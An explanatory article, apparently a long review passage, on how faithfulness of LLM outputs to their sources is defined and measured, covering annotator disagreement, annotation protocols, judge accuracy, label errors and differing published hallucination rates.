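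The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These rates are high because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, although nobody relabelled the other pairs. We should expect changes like these with five annotators. If 60% of all readers would accept a claim and 40% would reject it, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will reject it 32% of the time.

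To see whether the new labels were stable, the team had 100 different people label a random sample of the pairs. Their majority matched that of the first hundred on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, but matched the original labels on only 78% and 66%. The two panels also split their votes among the labels in similar proportions, with a distance of 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such similar splits for each pair.

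Both studies recommend recording the spread of judgments instead of a single label. This shows which verdicts are secure and keeps evaluators from penalising a model for agreeing with 45% of readers. But a hospital must still decide whether to use a summary that 70% of readers consider faithful, and anyone writing a legal requirement would face the same choice. The spread also depends on who the annotators are. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that individual annotators differ in how often they use each label and in how closely they agree with particular colleagues.

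Better instructions can remove some of the disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists ten sources of disagreement in three classes: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and the annotators' own behaviour. Of these, evaluators fully control only the guidelines.

### Training the readers

The most thorough attempt to write such guidelines is the "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) protocol from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). An annotator first reads the output without its source and judges whether all of it is understandable. If it is, the annotator reads the source and judges whether it would be accurate to say "according to the article" followed by the output. The whole output fails if any part is unsupported, and annotators may not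 make assumptions beyond what the text conveys.

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators over several rounds and added recurring hard cases to the guidelines. Five annotators judged each output. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported the output in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79.

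Two of the researchers also judged 50 answers to questions and 50 news summaries. They agreed with the annotators about whether the text was supported for 78% of the answers and 86% of the summaries, and tended to be stricter. For example, an answer about the singer John Mayer's charity cited a document that mostly calls him just "Mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers didn't, because the document left some doubt about whether this was the same person.

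Training greatly improves agreement, but mainly by teaching people to apply the same conventions. A second team with different training could agree equally well among themselves and still give different verdicts from the first. The protocol is also slow. Even practiced annotators averaged more than four minutes per news summary, so collecting 100 labels per item, as ChaosNLI did, would take over seven hours for a single summary.

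### What readers already know

Dagan and colleagues let annotators assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, but not specialised facts, such as that Yahoo bought Overture for $1.63 billion. Many facts fall in between. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that depends on whether "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football team. A model identified both names as Manchester United and accepted the claim, whereas an annotator who doesn't follow football might reject it.

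In that case, background knowledge connects the claim to the source. But the second sentence of Output D, that high blood pressure is a risk factor for stroke, doesn't depend on the trial report. Readers who accept it believed it before reading the report. Korman and colleagues exclude such claims by requiring that readers infer the hypothesis from the text itself. Under that rule, D fails for every group of readers, while the football claim passes for fans.

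Graded labels are another way to handle D. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates the sentences of a summary into several kinds, including these:

- "Explicitly supported" sentences follow from the document, and everything they describe has an equivalent there. Output A probably belongs here.
- "Implicitly supported" sentences follow from the document but go beyond what it spells out, like the 4% rate of side effects in the earlier example, which a reader has to calculate.
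- "Out-dependent" sentences rely on outside knowledge for their support, like the second sentence of D.
- "Fabricated" sentences have no support in the document or in outside knowledge.

FaithBench, a benchmark in the next section, also has intermediate labels. These labels let readers who disagree about whether D is acceptable still agree on how to describe it. But annotators need to know what is true to apply them. They can't tell whether "prevents strokes" in output C is fabricated or out-dependent without looking up research on the drug, so they end up partly measuring factuality.

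The strict AIS rule against further assumptions avoids this, but no reader can follow it completely. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*. A reader can conclude from it that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if they already know that these three films make up the trilogy.

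### Supported claims that mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, which includes giving them as much information as they need, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In Grice's best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and attendance has been regular. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. Grice called something suggested in this way, without being stated, an implicature.

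Implicature can make a logically sound claim misleading. "One patient had severe side effects" is literally true if two patients did, but most people will take it to mean exactly one. Korman and colleagues cite guidelines from a later PASCAL competition under which "30 people were killed" in a train accident doesn't entail "27 people died", presumably for this reason. They also accept implicatures as support. They say that a text stating that most passengers survived a crash entails that some died, although the text would still be true if everyone had survived. A reader who applies strict logic would give the opposite verdict in both cases.

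Output E misleads by omission. A patient who reads only that the drug lowered blood pressure will probably assume that the trial found no serious harm. Guidelines conflict on whether such an omission makes a text unfaithful. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) counts a summary sentence as consistent with its source even if it leaves out "one, some or all" of the details. Under AIS, annotators should fail an output that misrepresents its source because it is "missing important context". E would pass under the first set of guidelines but could fail under AIS if the annotator considers the missing information important.

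A definition written for a single field can specify which information is important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes that AI systems write from transcripts, gives alternative wordings of a prompt for an LLM judge. The version in use instructs the judge not to flag omissions. Another treats a clinically significant omission as an error and lists what qualifies: a finding, diagnosis, medication, allergy, safety instruction or warning sign that is in the transcript and material to the patient's care. Under that wording, E would very likely fail.

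This reply deals best with omission, because annotators can check a list much more consistently than they can judge "importance". They still have to decide what is "material", and a lawyer summarising contracts would need a different list. Scores from the two wordings also aren't comparable, because the broader one measures completeness as well as faithfulness.

### Hedges and vague words

Summaries often change "may" to "does". If a source says that a drug may reduce the risk of stroke, a summary saying that it does is making a stronger claim, and a doctor might prescribe the drug because of that claim. Yet annotators have accepted similar changes. In the data of Dagan and colleagues, one text says that people first settled the site of Jakarta "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The hypothesis drops "perhaps", but is still marked as entailed by the text. Another text says that, according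 to the government, two out of three Americans are fat, and it is marked as entailing that two out of three Americans are fat. Dagan and colleagues acknowledge that neither inference is certain, but their definition only requires an inference to be very probable.

A definition for a particular field can resolve most of this disagreement by requiring a summary to keep every hedge and attribution. AIS comes close to this requirement, since an output fails if it misrepresents its source by "changing only slight details". The 2025 summarisation guidelines are more lenient and allow broader or more specific terms, as long as the summary keeps the original information.

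Vague words are harder to set rules for. If a report says that "many" patients improved and a summary says "most", whether the summary is faithful depends on how large a share the reader takes "many" to mean. Numbers can raise the same problem. Seo and colleagues mention a document that gives a figure as 1000.3 and a claim that gives it as 1000, where the context suggests that the figure needn't be exact. An evaluator can set a tolerance for rounding, but can't work out what share "many" refers to if the source doesn't give it.

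### Sources that are unclear or contradict themselves

Suppose a report says, "The patients took the drug with a common painkiller. It caused nausea." A summary that says the drug caused the nausea is faithful if "it" refers to the drug, but unfaithful if "it" refers to the painkiller. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) focuses on ambiguity in the summary rather than the source, and calls a summary ambiguous only if its plausible interpretations lead to different verdicts. It recommends filtering out ambiguous summaries before measuring faithfulness, so that evaluators aren't penalised for choosing one reasonable interpretation over another.

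AIS does something similar. Annotators can flag an item if its source is unclear or requires expert knowledge, and they check whether the source supports an output only if they understand the output. But this filtering can hide bad performance. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' tests, a small model that wasn't trained for the task had an AIS score of 82.6%, not far below the 87.9% of a trained version. These scores exclude answers that annotators didn't understand, and they understood just 43% of the untrained model's answers, compared with 99% of the trained model's. Of all its answers, about 36% of the untrained model's were both understandable and supported, against 87% for the trained one. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of outputs they excluded along with a faithfulness score.

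Readers also disagree about what is ambiguous. One news summary describes a television presenter who left out the letter "c" when writing "the word" on a whiteboard, but the summary doesn't identify the word. The annotators considered this understandable and the researchers didn't. On news summaries in general, the two groups agreed about understandability no more often than by chance. Failing every doubtful sentence, as the grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* requires, makes the labels more consistent but gives unclear sentences the same label as false ones.

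A source can also contradict itself. Korman and colleagues imagine a witness who testifies to being at a friend's house at 7:30 pm and later testifies to being at the gym at that time on the same day. Under the formal definition of entailment, this testimony entails every sentence, because no situation makes all of it true. Their own definition gives the more sensible result that the testimony entails each of the two statements. But a summary that reports only the gym would then count as faithful, even though the contradiction may be the most important thing in the testimony. An evaluator again needs a rule about omissions to catch the missing contradiction.

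### Translation

When a model translates a text, fidelity to the wording can conflict with fidelity to the effect on readers. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964), the linguist and Bible translator Eugene Nida distinguished "formal equivalence", which keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the original, from "dynamic equivalence", in which the translator aims for the same response from new readers that the original readers had. Paul's letter to the Romans tells church members to greet one another with a holy kiss. One of Nida's examples of dynamic equivalence is J. B. Phillips's English version, which has them give one another a hearty handshake.

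An entailment test would reject "handshake" as a translation of "kiss", since a kiss doesn't entail a handshake. A reader who wants to know how the instruction would have felt to its original audience might still prefer "handshake". Here it is best to set the standard by the translation's purpose. A court needs the literal meaning of a foreign contract, while an advertiser mostly cares about a translation's effect on its audience.

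The philosopher W. V. Quine argued more radically in *Word and Object* (1960) that two complete translation schemes could conflict with each other yet both fit everything a language's speakers say and do, and that no fact would make one of them right. In his example, a linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because whenever one is present, so is the other. Asking more questions doesn't settle which it means, since the linguist can adjust the translation of other words, such as "same" and "one", to fit either choice.

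Philosophers still dispute this conclusion, and no annotation protocol could settle it. But it matters less for evaluation than Nida's problem. Quine's rival translation schemes fit every possible observation of the speakers, so choosing one over another would never cause a mistake that anyone could notice, whereas a patient can notice if a translated leaflet gets the dose wrong.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking data

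Datasets for testing faithfulness checkers contain both ambiguous cases and mistakes. Seo and colleagues looked for both in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a document, a statement and a label saying whether the document supports the statement. They had already removed statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could refer to anything.

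Four language models checked every example. If at least one of them disagreed with the label, and three LLM judges approved of its reasoning, the example went to two of the researchers. This left 344 examples to check by hand, at about four minutes each. They found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the total), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and in the other 68 the model was wrong. They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

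| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document gives only part of a name, and the statement gives all of it |
| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3, and the statement says 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Carelessness therefore explains some of the disagreement between models and labels, but ambiguity explains more. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples. They also didn't check the examples on which the models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any mistakes that people and models share.

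Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck, the small trained checker, fell from second to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues rightly conclude that bad labels can distort comparisons, but their own procedure could also introduce a bias. They corrected a label only if a large language model had disagreed with it, so the corrections moved the labels towards those models' answers. They excluded the four models that checked the labels from the ranking, but o1 and the other large models in it probably make similar judgments.

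The same selection would explain a result that Seo and colleagues find puzzling. On the ambiguous examples, o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 out of 100 against the original labels, lower than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Every one of these examples was included because some large model had disagreed with its label, so a similar model would be expected to disagree too. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. Agreement between the two best models in the ranking, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is more informative than o1's score. They gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones, so replacing human readers with strong models doesn't remove the disagreement.

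## How accurate are the automatic measures?

Researchers test a faithfulness measure by running it on outputs that people have labelled and comparing its results with the labels. Since some labels are disputed or wrong, even an ideal measure wouldn't match them all.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

The simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of outputs on which the measure agrees with the label, but it is a poor guide when errors are rare. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report results on 558 news-article summaries, 57 of which people had labelled unsupported. Their company sells GauntletScore, a checker that combines three commercial models. Readers A and B in the table are two of those models used alone.

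| Checker | Supported summaries accepted (of 501) | Unsupported summaries caught (of 57) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 501 | 0 | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Reader B | 492 | 19 | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| Reader A | 488 | 21 | 91.2% | 67.1% |
| GauntletScore | 476 | 33 | 91.2% | 76.5% |

A checker that accepts everything is right 89.8% of the time and catches nothing. Reader B has the highest accuracy in the table even though it misses two-thirds of the unsupported summaries. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight:

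$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported outputs accepted}}{\text{all supported outputs}} + \frac{\text{unsupported outputs caught}}{\text{all unsupported outputs}}\right)$$

The drawback is that half of the result now depends on only 57 summaries. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's 76.5% runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

Some measures give a score instead of a verdict. Researchers evaluate these measures with AUROC, which doesn't require a pass mark, or by their correlation with human ratings. Both methods can hide a consistent bias. A judge that rates every summary two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with their ratings, but it will pass many summaries that they would fail.

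### Checking single claims

The main public ranking of checkers is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It combines 11 datasets in which each item has a document, a claim and an expert label for whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark with ten of these datasets, and the benchmark's maintainers later added RAGTruth. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody planted errors in them. A system's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets, which all count equally even though the smallest has 358 test claims and RAGTruth has 16,371.

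In 2024, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led the ranking. By 15 November 2026, "decision models" held the top five places. This new kind of model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their averages ranged from 78.5% for Liquid AI's d1-ultra to 79.5% for Bespoke Labs' Nimble. Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore on all 29,320 test claims and also got 79.5%, with a 95% interval about two points wide, so these differences are too small to matter. They have a commercial interest in the result, but they fixed the system in advance, ran the test once and published every verdict, so outsiders can check the score, though they can't rerun the product. Some of the models may have seen the public test labels in training.

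The averages hide large differences between datasets. The five leading models score 89% to 92% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which has answers to experts' questions. Unreliable labels may be part of the reason such different systems all score barely above chance on ExpertQA, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### Checking whole answers

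RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data from six language models. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The leaderboard splits these texts into claims, but *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whole responses. Of the 2,675 responses, 943 had at least one marked passage. The judges had instructions to flag any substantive claim that the source doesn't support, even if it might be true, so output D would fail.

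| Judge | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| TypeSafe's Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8% |
| Cloudflare's Clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% |

GPT-6 Sol, the only general-purpose model here that generates its verdicts as text, has the same balanced accuracy as Decider but makes the opposite kind of error. A hospital checking discharge letters would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol and accept that staff must reread more than a quarter of the faithful letters. A company that automatically deletes whatever the checker flags might prefer Decider. Balanced accuracy doesn't help with this choice because it gives both kinds of error equal weight.

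Clef's score also depends on the unit of text, with 87.3% on the leaderboard's RAGTruth claims and 68.2% on whole responses. The prompts also differed, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Isolated errors are the hardest to catch. Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more marked passages but only 57% of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of those with one. This matters more as models improve, because when a model rarely errs, most of its faulty responses will contain a single error. Decider's rate also fell from 71% to 42% when the annotators had marked the errors only as subtle.

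The judges' stated confidence helps only a little in finding their mistakes. Across five kinds of error, including unfaithfulness to a source, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or more for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. A reviewer who rechecked only the verdicts below 90% would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

A second checker helps more, because different models often fail on different texts. GPT-6 Sol and Decider were both wrong on only 4% of the RAGTruth responses. When Liu and colleagues passed Decider's least confident verdicts to Jev, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, at about 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's price. They used the same data to choose what share of verdicts to pass on, but on held-out responses the gain was at most half a point smaller. Agreement between checkers is useful too. In the GauntletScore test, Readers A and B both confidently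 accepted a fifth of all claims, and their verdicts on those claims matched the labels 98.7% of the time.

### Cases on which detectors disagree

FaithBench, from 2024, consists of summaries written by ten language models. The summaries were chosen because existing detectors disagreed about them. Annotators, many of them specialists in hallucination detection, could label a passage "questionable" if it was a borderline case, or "benign" if the source didn't support it but a reader would probably not object. The second sentence of output D would probably be labeled benign. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62% on these summaries.

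That figure is low partly because of how the cases were selected. If two detectors disagree on every case, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%. FaithBench therefore doesn't measure how detectors perform on ordinary summaries, and the detectors it tested are now old. Its labels are still useful because they let an evaluator distinguish a detector that flags harmless background information from one that misses a reversed finding.

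### Scores on a scale

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) compares research on summarisation, question answering and translation. It finds that LLM judges commonly correlate most strongly with human judgment, which fits the results of Kulkarni and colleagues. But a high correlation doesn't show what a particular score means, for example whether an output that scores 4 out of 5 could contain a false sentence.

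Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested this at the travel company Expedia. They took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer service conversations and replaced between one and five sentences with unfaithful versions. GPT-4o had written these by either changing a fact or adding one. Several models then rated the summaries from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). GPT-4's average ratings were:

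| Sentences replaced | Changed facts | Added facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| One | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| Two | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| All five | 1.06 | 1.29 |

A typical summary with one invented addition would pass if the pass mark were 4. This is partly because the rubric allowed a 3 for unverifiable material that didn't harm the reader's experience. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings when it didn't have to explain them, with an average of 2.16 for summaries with an addition in every sentence. Claude 3 Haiku was nearly useless as a judge, and gave an average of 4.65 to summaries with a changed fact in every sentence.

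GPT-4 also failed every time on a case much like output B. The source said that a pending card charge would be dropped automatically, and GPT-4 did not detect the word "not" inserted in the altered summary.

These models are all outdated, so the ratings are only of historical interest. The method is still worth reusing because anyone with a set of trusted summaries can plant errors in them and measure how far a current judge's score falls. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result would still need to be checked against real outputs.

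### What makes judges less reliable

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had language models compare 900 answers to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. When asked whether the answers were faithful to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 442. When asked whether the answers were factually correct, they flagged 430 and 397. Human annotators, who also judged correctness, flagged 401.

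Many of GPT-5.4's extra flags were probably right by the standard of faithfulness, since the answers often added true details that weren't in the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently treated such details as allowed under the same prompt. In further tests with GPT-5 mini, longer and more structured instructions made no detectable difference. Specifying whether details missing from the reference count as errors was the important change.

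Asking a more specific question helps on some datasets but not others. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that asking Jev specifically about faithfulness, instead of a generic question, raised its AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880. On LLM-AggreFact and another dataset of summaries, the best generic question came within 0.03 of the best specific one.

Long sources lower the scores somewhat. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more, and Reader A's fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not be the only cause. Long articles with multi-sentence summaries were especially difficult for the leading decision models, which scored 64% to 68% on the news summaries in the first table. GauntletScore did better there mainly on summaries with a single wrong detail, which it could isolate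 by reading one sentence at a time. (AI agents did this analysis of the errors, and no person checked it.)

*DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested models on specialist texts by having them judge whether abstracts supported the scientific claims that cited them. GPT-5.4 recognised only 62% of the supported claims and marked another 33% as lacking enough evidence. The much older GPT-4 recognised 81%, but was worse than GPT-5.4 at spotting claims that really did lack evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the opposite way from GPT-5.4. Newer models are therefore not always better judges, and a model that is too strict for one field may suit another.

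There is little evidence on languages other than English. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tried to provoke unfaithful answers in English and Arabic. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) One model reads a passage and writes a trick question, such as one that assumes the Normans came from southern France. A second model answers from the passage, and three others vote on whether the answer is faithful. The voting models found more unfaithfulness in Arabic than in English, in both question answering and summarisation.

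No people labelled the outputs, so the extra failures in Arabic could be mistakes by the answering models or by the juries. Alotaibi and colleagues also report that their method has difficulty detecting subtle unfaithfulness that doesn't contradict the source outright, particularly across languages. They measure how often the jurors agree, but three models that miss the same errors would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Anyone who wants to use a judge in Arabic still needs Arabic outputs labelled by people.

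Judges may also favour outputs from their own model family, perhaps because they share its mistakes. The FACTS Grounding benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024) averages the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to avoid relying on one family. Alotaibi and colleagues separated the jury from the other models for a similar reason, but didn't test whether this improved the verdicts.

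Two of the judges used by Valjakka and colleagues also wrote some of the answers, which allows a small check of whether judges favour their own answers. With the correctness prompt, Gemma 2 9B missed 33% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 28% in Llama's and 40% in Mistral's. Llama 3 8B missed 63% in its own, 51% in Gemma's and 76% in Mistral's. Both judges missed the largest share in Mistral's answers, not their own. Other differences between the answers mattered more than favouritism here, but these results don't rule out favouritism in larger models or in judgments of faithfulness.

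Judges can also fail on unfamiliar material. On answers from very small models, the LLM judge that Cherif tested tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones, as did semantic entropy.

### How many errors get through?

Wrong labels probably make the measures look somewhat worse than they are. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,835 news summaries from two older datasets. Two reviewers then re-examined 141 cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. Both models contradicted the label in 84 of these cases, and the reviewers sided with the models in 70 of them. The team estimates that correcting the labels raises the models' measured accuracy by 2 to 9 points, depending on the model and dataset.

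The true gain is probably smaller. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' explanations before deciding, and nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the label. Seo and colleagues' corrections had a similar bias.

With that caveat, the GauntletScore test provides the best available error rates for single claims, because it covers 11 datasets and reports both kinds of error. Hobbs and Hinson tested Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The other figures cover the full test set, and all are averages over the datasets.

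| Checker | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 22.8% | 18.1% |
| Reader C | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| Reader A | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Reader B | 33.7% | 11.6% |

A strong current checker therefore misses about a fifth of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about a fifth of supported ones, though both true rates may be a few points lower. A more lenient checker misses about a third and wrongly flags about a tenth. These averages are a weak guide to any particular use because error rates vary widely between datasets. GauntletScore missed between 7% and 42% of unsupported claims and flagged between 4% and 40% of supported ones, depending on the dataset. On whole responses in RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol missed fewer than Decider (6% against 32%) but wrongly flagged more (29% against 3%).

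Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Only 8% of the RAGTruth claims on the leaderboard are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of them, but about two-thirds of the claims it flagged were supported, so a reviewer would have to read every flagged claim to find the real errors.

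## How often are current models unfaithful, and why do published rates differ?

In August 2025, a public leaderboard counted 1.4% of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5 as hallucinated. Four months later, 30% of its answers failed on another leaderboard. Both tests told GPT-5 to use only the documents it was given. The rates differ because the tests differed in their documents, answer lengths, checkers and rules for refusals.

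### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has compared models since 2023 by having each one summarise the same set of articles. A classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) scores each summary against its article on a scale from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one invented detail can count as much as one that is wrong throughout. The OECD's catalogue describes HHEM as a small language model trained first on entailment data and then on summaries.

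The original test set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* page preserves the results from 12 August 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 1.4%, GPT-4o 1.5% and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9%. With about 1,000 summaries per model, chance can move a rate of 1.4% by about 0.7 points either way, so the test couldn't distinguish the three GPT models. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, also had a lower rate (3.7%) than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%). Qwen's summaries averaged 65 words and Claude's 107, which gave Claude more chances to make a mistake.

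In late 2025, Vectara switched to a new set of about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. About half are complex, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Most of the leading models did much worse on the new set than on the old one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. On the old set it had scored 2.9%, twice the rate of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

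Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. Difficulty is probably part of the reason, but summaries of longer articles may also have been longer. The new prompt caps a summary at 20% of the article's length, which is 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims has about a 40% chance. A model can therefore have a higher rate on long articles even if its error rate per claim is the same.

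Some of the increase may also come from HHEM's errors. Checkers tend to be less accurate on long sources, as the GauntletScore results showed, and Vectara's figures don't separate the models' errors from the classifier's. The new prompt is also stricter because it forbids inference. A summary of the drug trial that included a calculated 4% rate of side effects would break the rules even though the source entails that rate.

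### Refusals

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes a separate "answer rate". On the old leaderboard, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but summarised only 89.5% of the documents. A model that refuses to summarise the hardest articles can look more faithful than one that attempts them all. Vectara's chart of the best 25 models on the new set includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this advantage.

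The old board's documentation describes a different safeguard, which was to score models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarised. But some of the published rates, such as 0.9%, are impossible with 831 documents, because seven failures would round to 0.8% and eight to 1.0%. By the time it published those rates, Vectara had apparently stopped applying the rule and was scoring each model on whichever documents that model had summarised.

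### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, treats refusals the opposite way. Each of its 1,719 examples pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request for a long response, such as a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question. LLM judges first fail any response that contains a claim the document doesn't support. They then fail any response that doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports everything in it. For example, a response fails if it says only that a company faced challenges when the question was why its revenue fell.

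The two rules can produce very different numbers. Suppose a model gets 100 requests, refuses ten and makes an unsupported claim in two of its 90 answers. Its hallucination rate is 2.2% under Vectara's rule, but 12% of its responses fail under the FACTS rule.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version with the same examples but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave passing answers to 74.2% of the examples, GPT-5 to 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro to 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 to 62.1%. GPT-5.1, which is newer than GPT-5, passed on only 50.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 15 models but still failed on just over a quarter of the examples, though some of these failures were evasive answers and some were probably mistakes by the judges.

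Changing the judges lowered scores a lot. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently from the benchmark's first version. On the second version, they scored 74.2% and 69.9%.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* contains the data to explain this drop. Its authors compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which the human raters had found faithful. The published precision and recall figures imply how many responses each judge accepted:

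| Judges | Responses accepted | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 79% | |
| First version: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% on average | 15%, 29%, 28% |
| Second version: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | 70% on average | 49%, 68% |

Replacing the judges and their prompt lowered the score on identical responses by about 16 points, about as much as the two Gemini models' scores fell. The new judges are better at catching unfaithful responses, but they also reject faithful ones more often (17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27% for GPT-5). On this sample, the old judges overstated faithfulness by about seven points and the new ones understated it by about eight.

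The four highest-scoring models in December 2025 came from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judges. Cheng and colleagues used two judges to reduce the effect of either one's bias, but this wouldn't help a model from a third company if both judges give higher scores to models from their own companies. Such bias can't fully explain the ranking, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had two of the lowest scores, 36.2% and 29.3%.

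### Rates from the developers

OpenAI's own figures mostly measure factual errors rather than unfaithfulness. Aigazine, a news site, reports from the system card for GPT-5.2 (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the AI grader could search the web. Output D's textbook fact about strokes would not count as an error under this measure.

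Both percentages describe the same model on the same kind of test, but the rate per response is seven times the rate per claim because a response contains many claims. The 0.8% is also not directly comparable with a failure rate on FACTS Grounding, because it is measured per claim in general conversation, whereas the FACTS Grounding rate is measured per response on long documents.

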